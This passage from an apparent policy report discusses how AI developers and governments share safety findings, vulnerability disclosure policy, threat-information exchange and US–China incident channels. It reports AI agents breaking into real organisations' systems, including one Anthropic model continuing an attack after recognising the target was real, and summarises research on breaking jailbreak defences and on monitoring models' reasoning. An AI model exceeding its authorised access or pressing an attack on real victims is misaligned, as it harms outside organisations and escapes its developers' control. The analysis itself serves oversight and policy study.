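Google's silence deprived researchers of evidence, but it probably exposed nobody to the same fault. Irregular had warned the developers concerned by 5 August, when it told Reuters that it had no open issues. Anthropic's three incidents involved three models. The oldest continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic thought this might mean that more advanced models respond better, but warned that three uncontrolled cases were too few to tell. Google had three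 more cases, and Gemini stopped in all of them, although it was not Google's latest model. Independent researchers could have compared the two sets of incidents in August if Google had described its own in enough detail. Google gave too little detail for this even in September, when it still didn't say which version of Gemini was involved.

The gaps in disclosure also affected how people understood the events. Constantin points out that four laboratories losing control of four models would raise concerns about the models' abilities, whereas one badly configured test raises concerns about how a supplier was managed. A government that believed four laboratories had lost control might restrict models when it should be inspecting test facilities. The misunderstanding was partly avoidable by early August, because Irregular had told Reuters that Meta's incident was the same issue Anthropic had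 disclosed. Whether the models behaved acceptably is a separate question. Some of Anthropic's runs continued after the model had seen evidence that it was attacking a real organisation, and Anthropic itself says that the lengths one model went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

### What private exchange has produced

All four developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum and had signed its information-sharing agreement more than a year before these incidents. Yet OpenAI and Meta say they learned of their cases from Irregular, which reached OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic. The agreement may not have been meant for such a case, because none of its categories neatly fits a contractor's wrongly connected machine.

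Members may have used the Forum to discuss the incidents without saying so. Felstead notes that very little is public about how the exchange works. Outsiders can't tell how quickly members pass on what they find, or whether a member has ever fixed a model because of information it received.

The tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other's models in 2025 produced more visible results, including evidence that GPT-4o was too willing to help with harmful requests. By then the model had been publicly available for about a year. Anthropic could have run some of its tests earlier as a paying customer, but it needed OpenAI's help to relax the safety filters. An earlier agreement might therefore have revealed the weakness sooner, if Anthropic's tests already existed.

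Researchers at rival companies also write papers together. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a group that included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar manipulation. The inventors of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the group broke most of them more than 90% of the time by adjusting its attacks to each one. It could do this because the inventors had published their methods. If a company had kept one of these defences secret and tested it only against standard attacks, it might have continued to trust the defence.

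Other joint papers set out a shared position. In July 2025 researchers from the same three companies and several other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which argues that developers should try to keep models' written reasoning readable, because reading it gives them a chance to notice bad intentions.

Outside evaluators could learn much more than a joint paper reveals. Amodei's September essay proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees, while a model is still in training. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI's later agreement with four evaluators is a step towards it. In China, regulators can inspect a company's training data and algorithms, Zhao told The Indian Express, but no independent evaluator has a right to stay inside the company during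 development.

An evaluator who works for two rival companies might recognise the same fault in both, but whether this helps the second company depends on what the evaluator may disclose. Irregular could warn its clients about a fault in its own machines, but an evaluator who finds a weakness in one company's model usually learns of it in confidence. Unless the contract permits a general warning, the evaluator may have to stay silent while the second company makes the same mistake.

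### Safety methods that spread without an agreement

Some safety methods have spread quite quickly between competitors, and between the United States and China, because they were published. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, which were already rivals, jointly published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. In 2022, OpenAI described how it had used the method to make a language model follow instructions, and in September 2023, Alibaba reported using it for its Qwen chat models.

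Direct preference optimisation, a simpler alternative, spread even faster. Researchers at Stanford published the method in May 2023. It trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without first building a separate model to score them. By January 2024, about seven months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had used it on its own published language model, with pairs chosen to make the answers more helpful and less harmful. DeepSeek did not need an agreement with Stanford to use the method.

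Both methods also make a chatbot more pleasant to use, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt them. A method that only made a model safer, or that made it slower or more expensive to run, might not spread as fast even if it were published. The adoption of these two methods therefore shows how fast published research can spread when companies have an incentive to use it. It is weaker evidence of how fast tests for deception or ways of containing AI agents would spread.

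Published reports also spread news of dangers across borders. Zhao said that on 1 September 2026 China's internet regulator called for vigilance about frontier models escaping the closed environments where developers test them. American companies had been publishing accounts of such incidents since July. Zhao didn't say these accounts had prompted the warning, but Chinese officials could read them without waiting for the incident channel the two governments were then discussing.

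Neither the transparency index nor the paper counts measure how much later safety findings arrive because companies withhold them. Estimating the delay would require knowing when a company first had each finding and when its competitors either learned it from the company or discovered it themselves. The 2026 incidents come close to supplying such dates, but only because the intrusions affected outsiders and the companies had to explain them. A company that develops a better test for deception does not have to tell anyone, so if a competitor later spends six months developing the same test, neither may ever find out that the work was duplicated.

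## What happens when states and firms keep software flaws and attacks to themselves?

Software flaws are better documented than unpublished safety tests because software makers log the reports they receive and usually credit the people who sent them. Researchers have used these logs to study a choice governments face when their own experts find a flaw. A government can tell the maker, who can then fix the flaw for every user, or keep it secret and use it to spy on foreign officials, terrorists or criminals. It can't do both for long, because its targets often run the same programs as its own hospitals and banks, and a fix protects them all.

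### The American review process

The United States decides whether to disclose software flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" means the interests at stake). When an agency finds or buys a flaw that the public doesn't know about, it is supposed to submit it to a board of members from the intelligence agencies and departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. They consider how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and what intelligence it would provide. Under the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), they should favour disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. The National Security Agency (NSA), which uses such flaws to gather intelligence, provides the board's secretariat.

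The results are mostly secret. In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public, according to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsidered cases from earlier years. The government doesn't know how many of the 39 the makers fixed. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that Congress also receives a classified report with the number of flaws that agencies submitted and the number they exempted from review. Without those numbers, the public can't tell whether the government disclosed nearly all the flaws it had or a small fraction of them.

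The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them first. A quarter of the flaws disclosed in 2023 came from earlier years, so an agency could use flaws secretly for long periods even if it eventually discloses most of them.

### China's reporting rule

Chinese rules that took effect in September 2021 give the state early notice of software flaws that private companies discover. China's internet regulator, police ministry and industry ministry issued the rules together (Cary and Del Rosso, *Sleight of hand*, 2023). The state must receive details of a flaw within two days of a bug report, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, and researchers may not publish those details before the maker has had a reasonable chance to release a fix.

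Accounts differ on who must report software flaws under China's rules. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) says Chinese providers of network products must report, while The Record later said the duty applied to any business operating in China. Garrigues' *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products* (2021), a law firm's summary, says the rules as a whole cover makers, network operators and platforms for security researchers. The rules require makers to report flaws but only encourage independent researchers to do so. They also forbid anyone to give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker.

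A maker may need weeks or months to fix a flaw, so the ministry knows about many flaws while users are still exposed. The Record, drawing on the study by Cary and Del Rosso, reported that the government passes the information to state-sponsored hackers, who exploit it. There is stronger evidence that Chinese intelligence has access to the reports than that it has used a particular one, because outsiders rarely find out how an attacker learned of a flaw. Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and that this probably reflected the rule's first full year. The groups could also have bought more flaws or become better at finding them.

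The rule doesn't seem to have stopped Chinese researchers from reporting flaws to foreign companies. The Atlantic Council's researchers counted the acknowledgements that five large companies published with their fixes and tentatively found no effect, according to SC Media (2022). The count covers less than a year under the rule, and it measures only whether the software maker received a report. If a Chinese company tells both Microsoft and the ministry about a flaw, Microsoft will credit it as before, even if a Chinese agency uses the flaw in the meantime. Before the rule, in 2018, China had also barred its researchers from hacking competitions abroad, which they had dominated for years.

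One incident may have taught companies to tell the state about flaws sooner. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business followed the usual custom and privately reported a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free component of many programs, to the foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the business for six months because the business had not promptly told it about the flaw.

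The American board reviews flaws that government agencies have found or bought, and private American researchers have no general duty to tell the government about theirs. The Chinese rule, by contrast, lets the state collect private companies' discoveries without paying for them. A 2024 European Union law also requires makers to report flaws quickly to the authorities, but only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so it gives governments much less that they could use in secret.

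China also keeps flaws from the public. In 2018 the security company Recorded Future found that the publication dates of at least 267 entries had been altered in a national database of software flaws overseen by China's main intelligence service. The company had earlier reported that the database was unusually late to list some serious flaws, and it thought the dates were changed to hide the delays.

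### The EternalBlue case

EternalBlue was the NSA's name for a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. It is the best-known case of a government losing control of a flaw it had kept secret.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 2012 | The NSA is using the flaw, which it keeps secret from Microsoft for about five years |
| August 2016 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announces that it has stolen NSA tools |
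| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a fix for the versions of Windows it still supports, after a warning from the NSA |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry, which the American and British governments later blame on North Korea, begins locking computers and demanding ransom |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya, which they blame on Russian military intelligence, begins destroying data in Ukraine and spreads abroad |

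Former officials told the *Washington Post* in May 2017 how long the NSA had kept the flaw. They said the tool had produced exceptional intelligence, and that staff had discussed whether it was too dangerous to keep.

WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and caused an estimated $4 billion to $8 billion in damage. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments and operations. The British health ministry put the cost to the health service at £92 million. The White House estimated the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion, including up to $300 million lost by the shipping company Maersk. These totals are rough because they depend on how one counts lost business, and many victims never published their losses.

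The loss from WannaCry cannot be meaningfully divided between the NSA and the owners of unpatched computers, because either could have prevented most of it. The fix had been available for 59 days when the attack began, and if everyone had installed it, WannaCry would have done very little damage. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, the fix would have had five years to spread, and North Korea would probably not have had a ready-made tool.

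Some evidence suggests that the owners of the infected computers were more to blame. Auditors found that every infected organisation in the English health service had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. The security company Kaspersky reported that about 98% of the infected computers it saw ran Windows 7, for which the fix was free. Some of their owners might also have ignored a fix in 2012, but any new computer they bought after that would have come with it. Owners of Windows XP computers have a better case against the NSA, because Microsoft still supported XP in 2012 but no longer did by 2017.

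The flaw accounts for less of NotPetya's damage. Its makers first got into Ukrainian companies through updates to an accounting program, and it could also spread to patched computers. Neither earlier disclosure nor prompt patching would have prevented all of the $10 billion loss. The theft also contributed to both attacks. A secret flaw that nobody else steals or finds harms only the agency's targets, so whether an agency should keep one depends on how well it guards its secrets. Because of the NSA's warning, the fix at least came out a month before the tool did.

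### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

A rival can also find a secret flaw on its own instead of stealing it. In 2017, two research groups estimated how often this happens and came to quite different answers.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied 207 exploits, which are working tools for using a flaw. A private group had developed them between 2002 and 2016, and the researchers treated it as a stand-in for a government agency. To measure the risk over a year, they counted how many of the flaws the group held at the start of a year had become public through other people's discoveries by the end. They then removed those flaws, repeated the count for each following year and took the median.

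In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris instead studied the records of four widely used products: the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android, and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. They looked for serious flaws that two different parties had reported to the maker.

| | Ablon | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 207 exploits held privately, 2002–2016 | 2,679 flaws reported to makers, 2009–2017 |
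| What counts as rediscovery | The flaw becomes public through someone else | A second party reports the flaw to the maker |
| Within about three months | 0.87% | 9.5% (Chrome), 20.2% (Android) |
| Within a year | 5.7% | 10.8% (Chrome), 21.9% (Android) |
| Whole data set | 40% over 14 years | 12.7% |

The rates differ partly because the kinds of flaws differ. A professional group keeps useful flaws and hopes others will miss them, while people who report flaws to Google may be finding the easier ones. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for finders, told Herr and colleagues that duplicates made up 16.9% of its most severe category but 28.1% of the next. Also, when one researcher finds several flaws in a program, others start looking there, so the second discovery isn't fully independent.

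Other features of the method also make Herr and colleagues' figures too low. Once a maker has released a fix, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so later discoveries aren't counted, even though criminals may still be making them. The records are also incomplete. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, had gone unnoticed for years before Google and a Finnish company separately discovered it within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records list only Google's researcher as the discoverer.

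Jason Healey of Columbia University told The Intercept (2017) that RAND's figure is too low for a different reason. It counts only discoveries that became public. Critics of government stockpiles worry more that a hostile agency or criminal group will find the same flaw and also keep it secret, and such a discovery would never appear in RAND's data. Ablon acknowledges that comparing several private collections would be better. Herr and colleagues add that other researchers can't easily check the result, because RAND had accurate dates for only about 127 of its flaws and published little more than summary statistics.

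The period chosen also makes a large difference. A quarter of the flaws in RAND's data had become public within about 18 months, which at a steady pace would be 17% a year, close to the figures for browsers and phones. The 5.7% annual figure is a median over a set that included older flaws, which had already stayed secret for a while. A new flaw may therefore be less likely to stay secret than that figure suggests.

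The first version of *Taking Stock* also had problems. It estimated that up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the American government had kept secret and others had rediscovered. Herr and colleagues removed this estimate three months later, saying that no public research had established what the government's flaws were like. They also lowered their rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. Some of the apparent duplicates in Chrome's records had come from Google's testing software or from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly.

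Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, concluded from RAND's figures that the American process might be working well even if it led to little disclosure, because a flaw kept secret was unlikely to become public soon. He mentioned that the figures left out the danger of theft, two months before WannaCry began.

Even RAND's low rate doesn't show that secrecy is worthwhile. At 5.7% a year, the chance of someone else publicly finding a flaw within five years is about 25%. A 5.7% annual chance of $10 billion in damage is an expected loss of $570 million a year, and the intelligence would have to be worth more than that to justify keeping the flaw secret. Few flaws could do so much harm, however, and most public discoveries lead to a fix rather than an attack. A single rate for all flaws is therefore a poor guide. An agency has a much stronger case for keeping a flaw in a rare piece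 of military equipment than one in Windows.

### What AI has changed

Both estimates describe people searching for flaws with the tools of 2017 or earlier. AI models can now do much of this work, and the number of known flaws is growing fast. The main public list, the catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gained more than 67,000 entries between January and 18 September 2026, or over 250 a day. *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (SC Media, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 for the year. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were about a third higher than a year before. AI isn't the only cause of the growth, since submissions had already risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

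AI could make flaws harder to keep secret. Suppose that only five teams in the world can find a certain flaw, each with a 1% chance of doing so in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 5%, close to RAND's figure. If AI gives 50 more teams the same ability, the chance rises to 42%. This assumes that the teams search independently. Teams that use the same model may find and miss the same flaws. The chance that at least one finds this flaw would then be lower, but if one did, many others would soon find it too.

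AI also reduces what a government gives up by reporting a flaw, because its experts can find a replacement sooner. Ablon's counterargument is that if software contains a great many flaws, fixing one protects users only modestly. AI could weaken that argument too if software makers use it to remove flaws faster than programmers add them, but nobody has yet shown that they can.

Finding flaws has also become easier than fixing them. In IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026), the consultant Cian Heasley says that AI produces more credible-looking reports, all of which someone has to assess, and that better records don't shorten any organisation's list of repairs. The owners of the computers that WannaCry infected had almost two months to fix the flaw it exploited. The American government now requires its agencies to fix certain particularly dangerous flaws within three days, according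 to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026).

AI companies have responded by restricting who can use their most capable models. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. It gave access to selected organisations rather than the public, through a programme called Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

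These partners write software that billions of people use, so their repairs also protect people who have no access to the model. A hospital in Kenya gets the same Windows update as a bank in New York. The makers of less common products gain much less. Heasley notes that attackers exploit flaws in products from many companies, including niche ones that few people monitor. A small firm that makes water pump controllers may have no access to the best model and no staff to act on what it finds. Chinese software makers are also outside such programmes, although foreign companies use some of their products.

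Outsiders also find it hard to check what a restricted model has achieved. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck found it odd that Anthropic's first announcement publicly identified only one flaw that Mythos had discovered. Anthropic later opened a public ledger and claimed 88 published security advisories, still far fewer than thousands. The gap may be proper if the other flaws are still going through coordinated disclosure. But while it lasts, outsiders cannot tell whether the company exaggerated or software makers are slow.

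### Threat information between firms

Companies under attack often have information that others need urgently. A bank that has stopped an intrusion may know which addresses the attackers used and how to recognise their software, and another bank with that information could block both within minutes. But news of an attack can frighten customers and investors, and regulators or claimants may use the details against the bank. Each bank also has a reason to use its competitors' warnings without sending any of its own, as in the model by Gordon and his colleagues.

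After a presidential directive in 1998, American industries began setting up information sharing and analysis centres, generally one for each sector, to make sharing easier. A centre can remove the victim's name from a report, combine the report with others and warn all its members. Anonymity protects a company's reputation, but it can also hide which members contribute nothing, unless the centre tracks contributions.

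There is good evidence that each organisation sees only a small part of what attackers are doing. In 2020 Xander Bouwman and his colleagues compared the threat information that two leading security companies sold to their customers. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both companies claimed to follow, only 2.5 to 4% of the information overlapped on average. When an item appeared in both, one company had it about a month before the other. Pooling the information would therefore have told each company's customers much more. The study doesn't show how many attacks pooling would have stopped, because many items go out of date quickly.

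The main American law on sharing such information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), it protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a threat with the government or each other. Sharing is voluntary, and the protection doesn't cover everything a company might want to say about an attack.

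Congress wrote the law to last ten years. It lapsed during the government shutdown that began in October 2025 and again briefly in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Temporary budget laws have revived it each time, most recently until 11 December 2026. That was still the deadline on 23 November, when Bureaucracy Times published *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

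Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has refused to allow a long extension without an amendment that has little to do with cybersecurity, which would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House has put an extension to 2035 into its annual defence bill, along with legal definitions for AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), by Lau, Frame and colleagues, reports that Democrats won both chambers in November. Paul should therefore lose his chair in January, but the law expires before then.

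The law's lapses give some indication of how much it matters. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. His members already had agreements and working relationships, so they may have depended on the law less than a company sharing for the first time would. Industry associations, by contrast, told Congress that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse through which companies and agencies are to find and fix flaws using AI. But the associations want the law extended, and the programme is too new to have shown results.

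Legal protection alone can't keep an information exchange going. The Department of Homeland Security runs a system that automatically passes threat information between computers. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the volume of information shared had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, while the 2015 law was in force, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing.

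The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which receives much of this information and warns others, lost about a third of its workforce in 2025. By Daniel's account, it has since sent fewer alerts. The White House says the agency has added more than 200 people to important roles and expects over 400 more.

The government will also require larger companies in 16 sectors, from energy to finance, to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The rule, described in *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (National Law Review, 2026), will probably take effect in early 2027. Other companies will benefit only if CISA has enough people to turn the reports into warnings.

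### One catalogue for everyone

Sharing information also depends on people knowing they are talking about the same flaw. Security companies, software makers and governments around the world use the CVE catalogue, which gives each publicly known flaw a number. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the catalogue with money from CISA. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract would run out the next day. CISA extended it by 11 months at the last moment.

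Existing CVE numbers would have survived, but software makers and security tools might have started labelling new flaws differently, and defenders would have lost time matching the labels. The scare led some of the catalogue's board members to propose an independent foundation to run it, and the EU opened its own database a month later. Both might reduce dependence on one government's budget, but several competing catalogues could also create the confusion that CVE exists to prevent.

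Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that CISA now calls the programme an "essential public good". In September 2026 the agency published a plan to improve the records, but the plan has no targets or deadlines. DiMolfetta reports in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) that supporters in Congress had meanwhile prepared an amendment that would write the agency's role into law. Rival states can use a catalogue of already public flaws without trusting each other, but the catalogue still needs funding.

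### When early warning reaches an attacker

Sharing flaws more widely can also help attackers. Since 2008 Microsoft has run a program that gives selected security companies technical details of flaws in its products shortly before it releases the fixes. Attackers can study a fix to find the flaw, and many customers are slow to install it, so the companies use the early details to build protection into their own products. But if one of them leaks the details, attackers can strike before anyone has a fix. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese company from the program for leaking.

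In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, a Microsoft program for storing and sharing documents. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China. It had seen the first attempts on 7 July, a day before it released its first fixes, which were incomplete. Members of the programme had received details of the flaws in the two weeks before that release, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a member had leaked them.

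The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a leak. A researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a competition in Berlin in May, which could have prompted others to look in the same place. The attackers may also have found the flaws independently. In Herr and colleagues' data on Android, 13.9% of serious flaws had a second finder within a month.

Microsoft acted before there was proof. Bloomberg reported in August that the company had stopped sending code that demonstrates a flaw to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. These members now get a general written description at the same time as the fix. Microsoft would not discuss what its investigation had found.

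The restriction follows from China's 2021 rule as much as from the suspected leak. A Chinese security company might keep every promise it made to Microsoft and still face a legal demand from its own government, so Microsoft could not rely on the company's honesty alone. The restriction hurts Chinese organisations that use Microsoft's products, because the companies that protect them now start work later than their foreign competitors. It may also hurt other countries, since attackers can use a compromised computer in China to attack one elsewhere.

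Microsoft responded by changing what it shares and when, rather than expelling every Chinese member. That works for flaws because sharing the details is much less dangerous once users have the fix. But a warning about an attack already under way loses most of its value to defenders if it is delayed, and sharing it gives the attackers little new information.

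## Which safety research can rivals share without strengthening each other?

Microsoft could make its warnings to Chinese security companies less risky by sending them later, because attackers gain much less from a flaw once users have the fix. AI safety research rarely has a date after which sharing it becomes much less risky, because a better way to train or test a model may help a rival for years. A leading company or country therefore has to decide which topics to share at all.

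### The case for withholding

In September 2026, President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to set up a channel for AI incidents, but he wanted to share little else. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He thought the United States was at least a year ahead. The country that is ahead has more to lose from exchanging research, and it can't take a finding back once a rival has read it.

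Safety research is also hard to separate from other AI research. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for whatever its raters prefer, so a government could use it to instil Communist Party ideology as easily as to prevent dangerous advice. Developers could use a test of a model's hacking ability to train the model to hack better. Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, has occasionally led to more efficient designs. These are especially useful to developers who are short of advanced chips, as many in China are because of American export controls.

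One such design is H3, a 2022 architecture from a group led by Stanford researchers that can generate text faster than a comparable transformer. Earlier interpretability work had traced a model's ability to continue patterns in its prompt to particular internal parts, and the group used a simple version of that task to help design H3. An official asked to approve an exchange of the earlier work could hardly have foreseen this use.

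China's researchers would probably make most of the same discoveries eventually, as RAND acknowledges, so withholding research may only delay them. But a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI progress becomes much faster.

These are good reasons not to share anything a rival could build into a better model. They apply less to other safety work, because a poorly controlled Chinese model endangers Americans too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developer is in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Even RAND, which is wary of technical cooperation, favours talks on risk management, thresholds for dangerous behaviour and incident reporting.

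### Four risks and four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to compare topics. They identify four risks of doing safety research with a rival:

- The work may advance AI for everyone, including abilities that a state would rather nobody else had.
- It may help the rival in particular to catch up.
- It may expose other secrets. To estimate the danger that AI poses to a country's power grid, for example, researchers may need to know how the grid works and where it is weak.
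- It may give the rival an opportunity to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in a jointly built system.

They then rate four areas in which cooperation has begun or has prominent supporters: verification, protocols, infrastructure, and evaluations. Verification here means checking claims about AI systems and the computers that run them. Protocols are written procedures, such as company safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research.

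| Area | Advances AI for everyone | Advances the rival | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

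Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly record what both sides already know, and writing them doesn't require access to a rival's systems. Verification usually confirms a claim that a developer has already made. For example, a check can confirm that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing how to train a better one. But inspectors in a data centre might see its security systems, and a rival that helped design the check could hide a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

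Shared computers are riskier because people can use them for almost anything, although each side could monitor the other's use of them. Evaluations are risky partly because testers try to get the best possible performance from a model. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some products.

Risks also vary within an area. The UK's AI Security Institute offers its testing software, Inspect, to everyone, and rivals can use it without revealing anything about their models. Protocols carry a political risk that the ratings barely reflect, because governments and companies have sometimes used international standards to favour their own industries.

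The ratings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues give reasons for each one, but they don't measure the risks or explain how a moderate risk differs from a high one. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and Chinese officials might judge some risks differently. For example, they might object to revealing the number of chips in a data centre, which an American inspector may consider harmless, because American export controls exist partly to limit that number. The US tightened those controls again two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

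The table also leaves out interpretability and training methods, where the argument for withholding research is strongest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the paper's main example of capability spillover, is not in any of the four areas.

Bucknall and colleagues also do not assess the benefits of cooperating in each area. In the earlier invented example, with w = 0.6, a side gains by sharing without getting anything back only if the safety benefit S is more than 1.5 times the rival's competitive gain c. A low-risk protocol with little safety benefit (S = 0.5, c = 0.5) fails this test, while a riskier exchange with a much larger benefit (S = 10, c = 6) passes. A government that chose topics only for their low risk might therefore spend years negotiating documents that prevent few accidents.

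### A common definition of an AI incident

The September agreement on an incident channel did not specify which incidents would justify its use or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, two experts suggest different tests. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would expect a report when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on cases that cause serious injury, damage or financial loss, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital and forcing it to close.

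The choice would have mattered in 2026. The table applies both tests to three real events and one imagined one, ignoring which country the victims were in.

| Event | Unauthorised access? | Serious harm? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Depends on how officials value the damage |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems and stops | Yes | No |
| Agents linked to Tencent look for information in a map app | Only if the app did not allow it | No known harm |
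| An AI agent accidentally shuts down a hospital's computers | Yes | Yes |

The harm test would have supported Google's decision not to publicise Gemini's intrusions. Under the access test, the authorities would have learned of the case. But they would also receive many trivial reports, and officials who receive thousands may overlook a serious one.

A definition must also cover cases where nobody yet knows who is responsible. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks, but the victim may be unable to tell them apart at first. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not an attack. A useful first report might therefore include when the activity began, which systems it reached,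 whether it had stopped and whether anyone had ordered it.

While negotiating such a definition, American and Chinese officials would each learn which events worry the other government and which agency there would answer a call. The Americans might learn more, because all three Chinese AI regulations that RAND counted in January 2025 required some kind of incident reporting, and China's experience could show them which rules produce useful reports. Neither side would have to disclose a model's training, test scores or weights.

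The reports would reveal more than the definition. China would have learned from a full account of the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI's agents could exploit a previously unknown software flaw. The first report could leave out the model's name and the technique and still list the addresses the other side should block.

The definition does little by itself. Triolo says each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", as Chan put it in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), and American companies face lawsuits. Each government would also need staff who can judge a report. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies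 that can evaluate models and set thresholds.

### A test for help with biological weapons

Sharing a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon could prevent far more harm, but would also reveal far more. Several developers can no longer rule out a high risk that people will misuse their models in this way, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, and others are about to release similarly capable models with open weights. A test can prevent such a release only if it is run before the weights are published. American security companies have said that models from the Beijing company Moonshot AI can be tricked into giving recipes for biological weapons. If so, better testing at Moonshot would also protect people in the United States.

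One common type of test measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's help. In a trial Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only internet access averaged 25%, and those who could also use Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic published the design and the scores but withheld the detailed marking scheme.

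Each part of such a test would tell a rival something different.

| Part of the test | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|
| Design, such as comparing groups with and without the model | How to measure uplift, which is already public |
| Tasks | Which steps the other side's experts consider hardest for an attacker |
| Marking scheme | What a good answer contains, and so parts of a workable plan |
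| Techniques for getting the best from a model | How to improve other models' performance |
| Scores | How capable the tested model is, even if it is unreleased |

The marking scheme is the most dangerous part, because a terrorist who stole it could use it as effectively as a government could. Tasks written with the help of government scientists might also reveal what a country's biodefence laboratories know. The prompting techniques are less useful for weapons but more useful for competing with the other side's products.

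The United States would also learn from a Chinese test. Chinese specialists know which dangerous material is available in Chinese, and they may notice when a model refuses a question in English but answers it in Chinese. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluation across languages a particularly promising reason to cooperate, since no country knows all the necessary languages and cultures.

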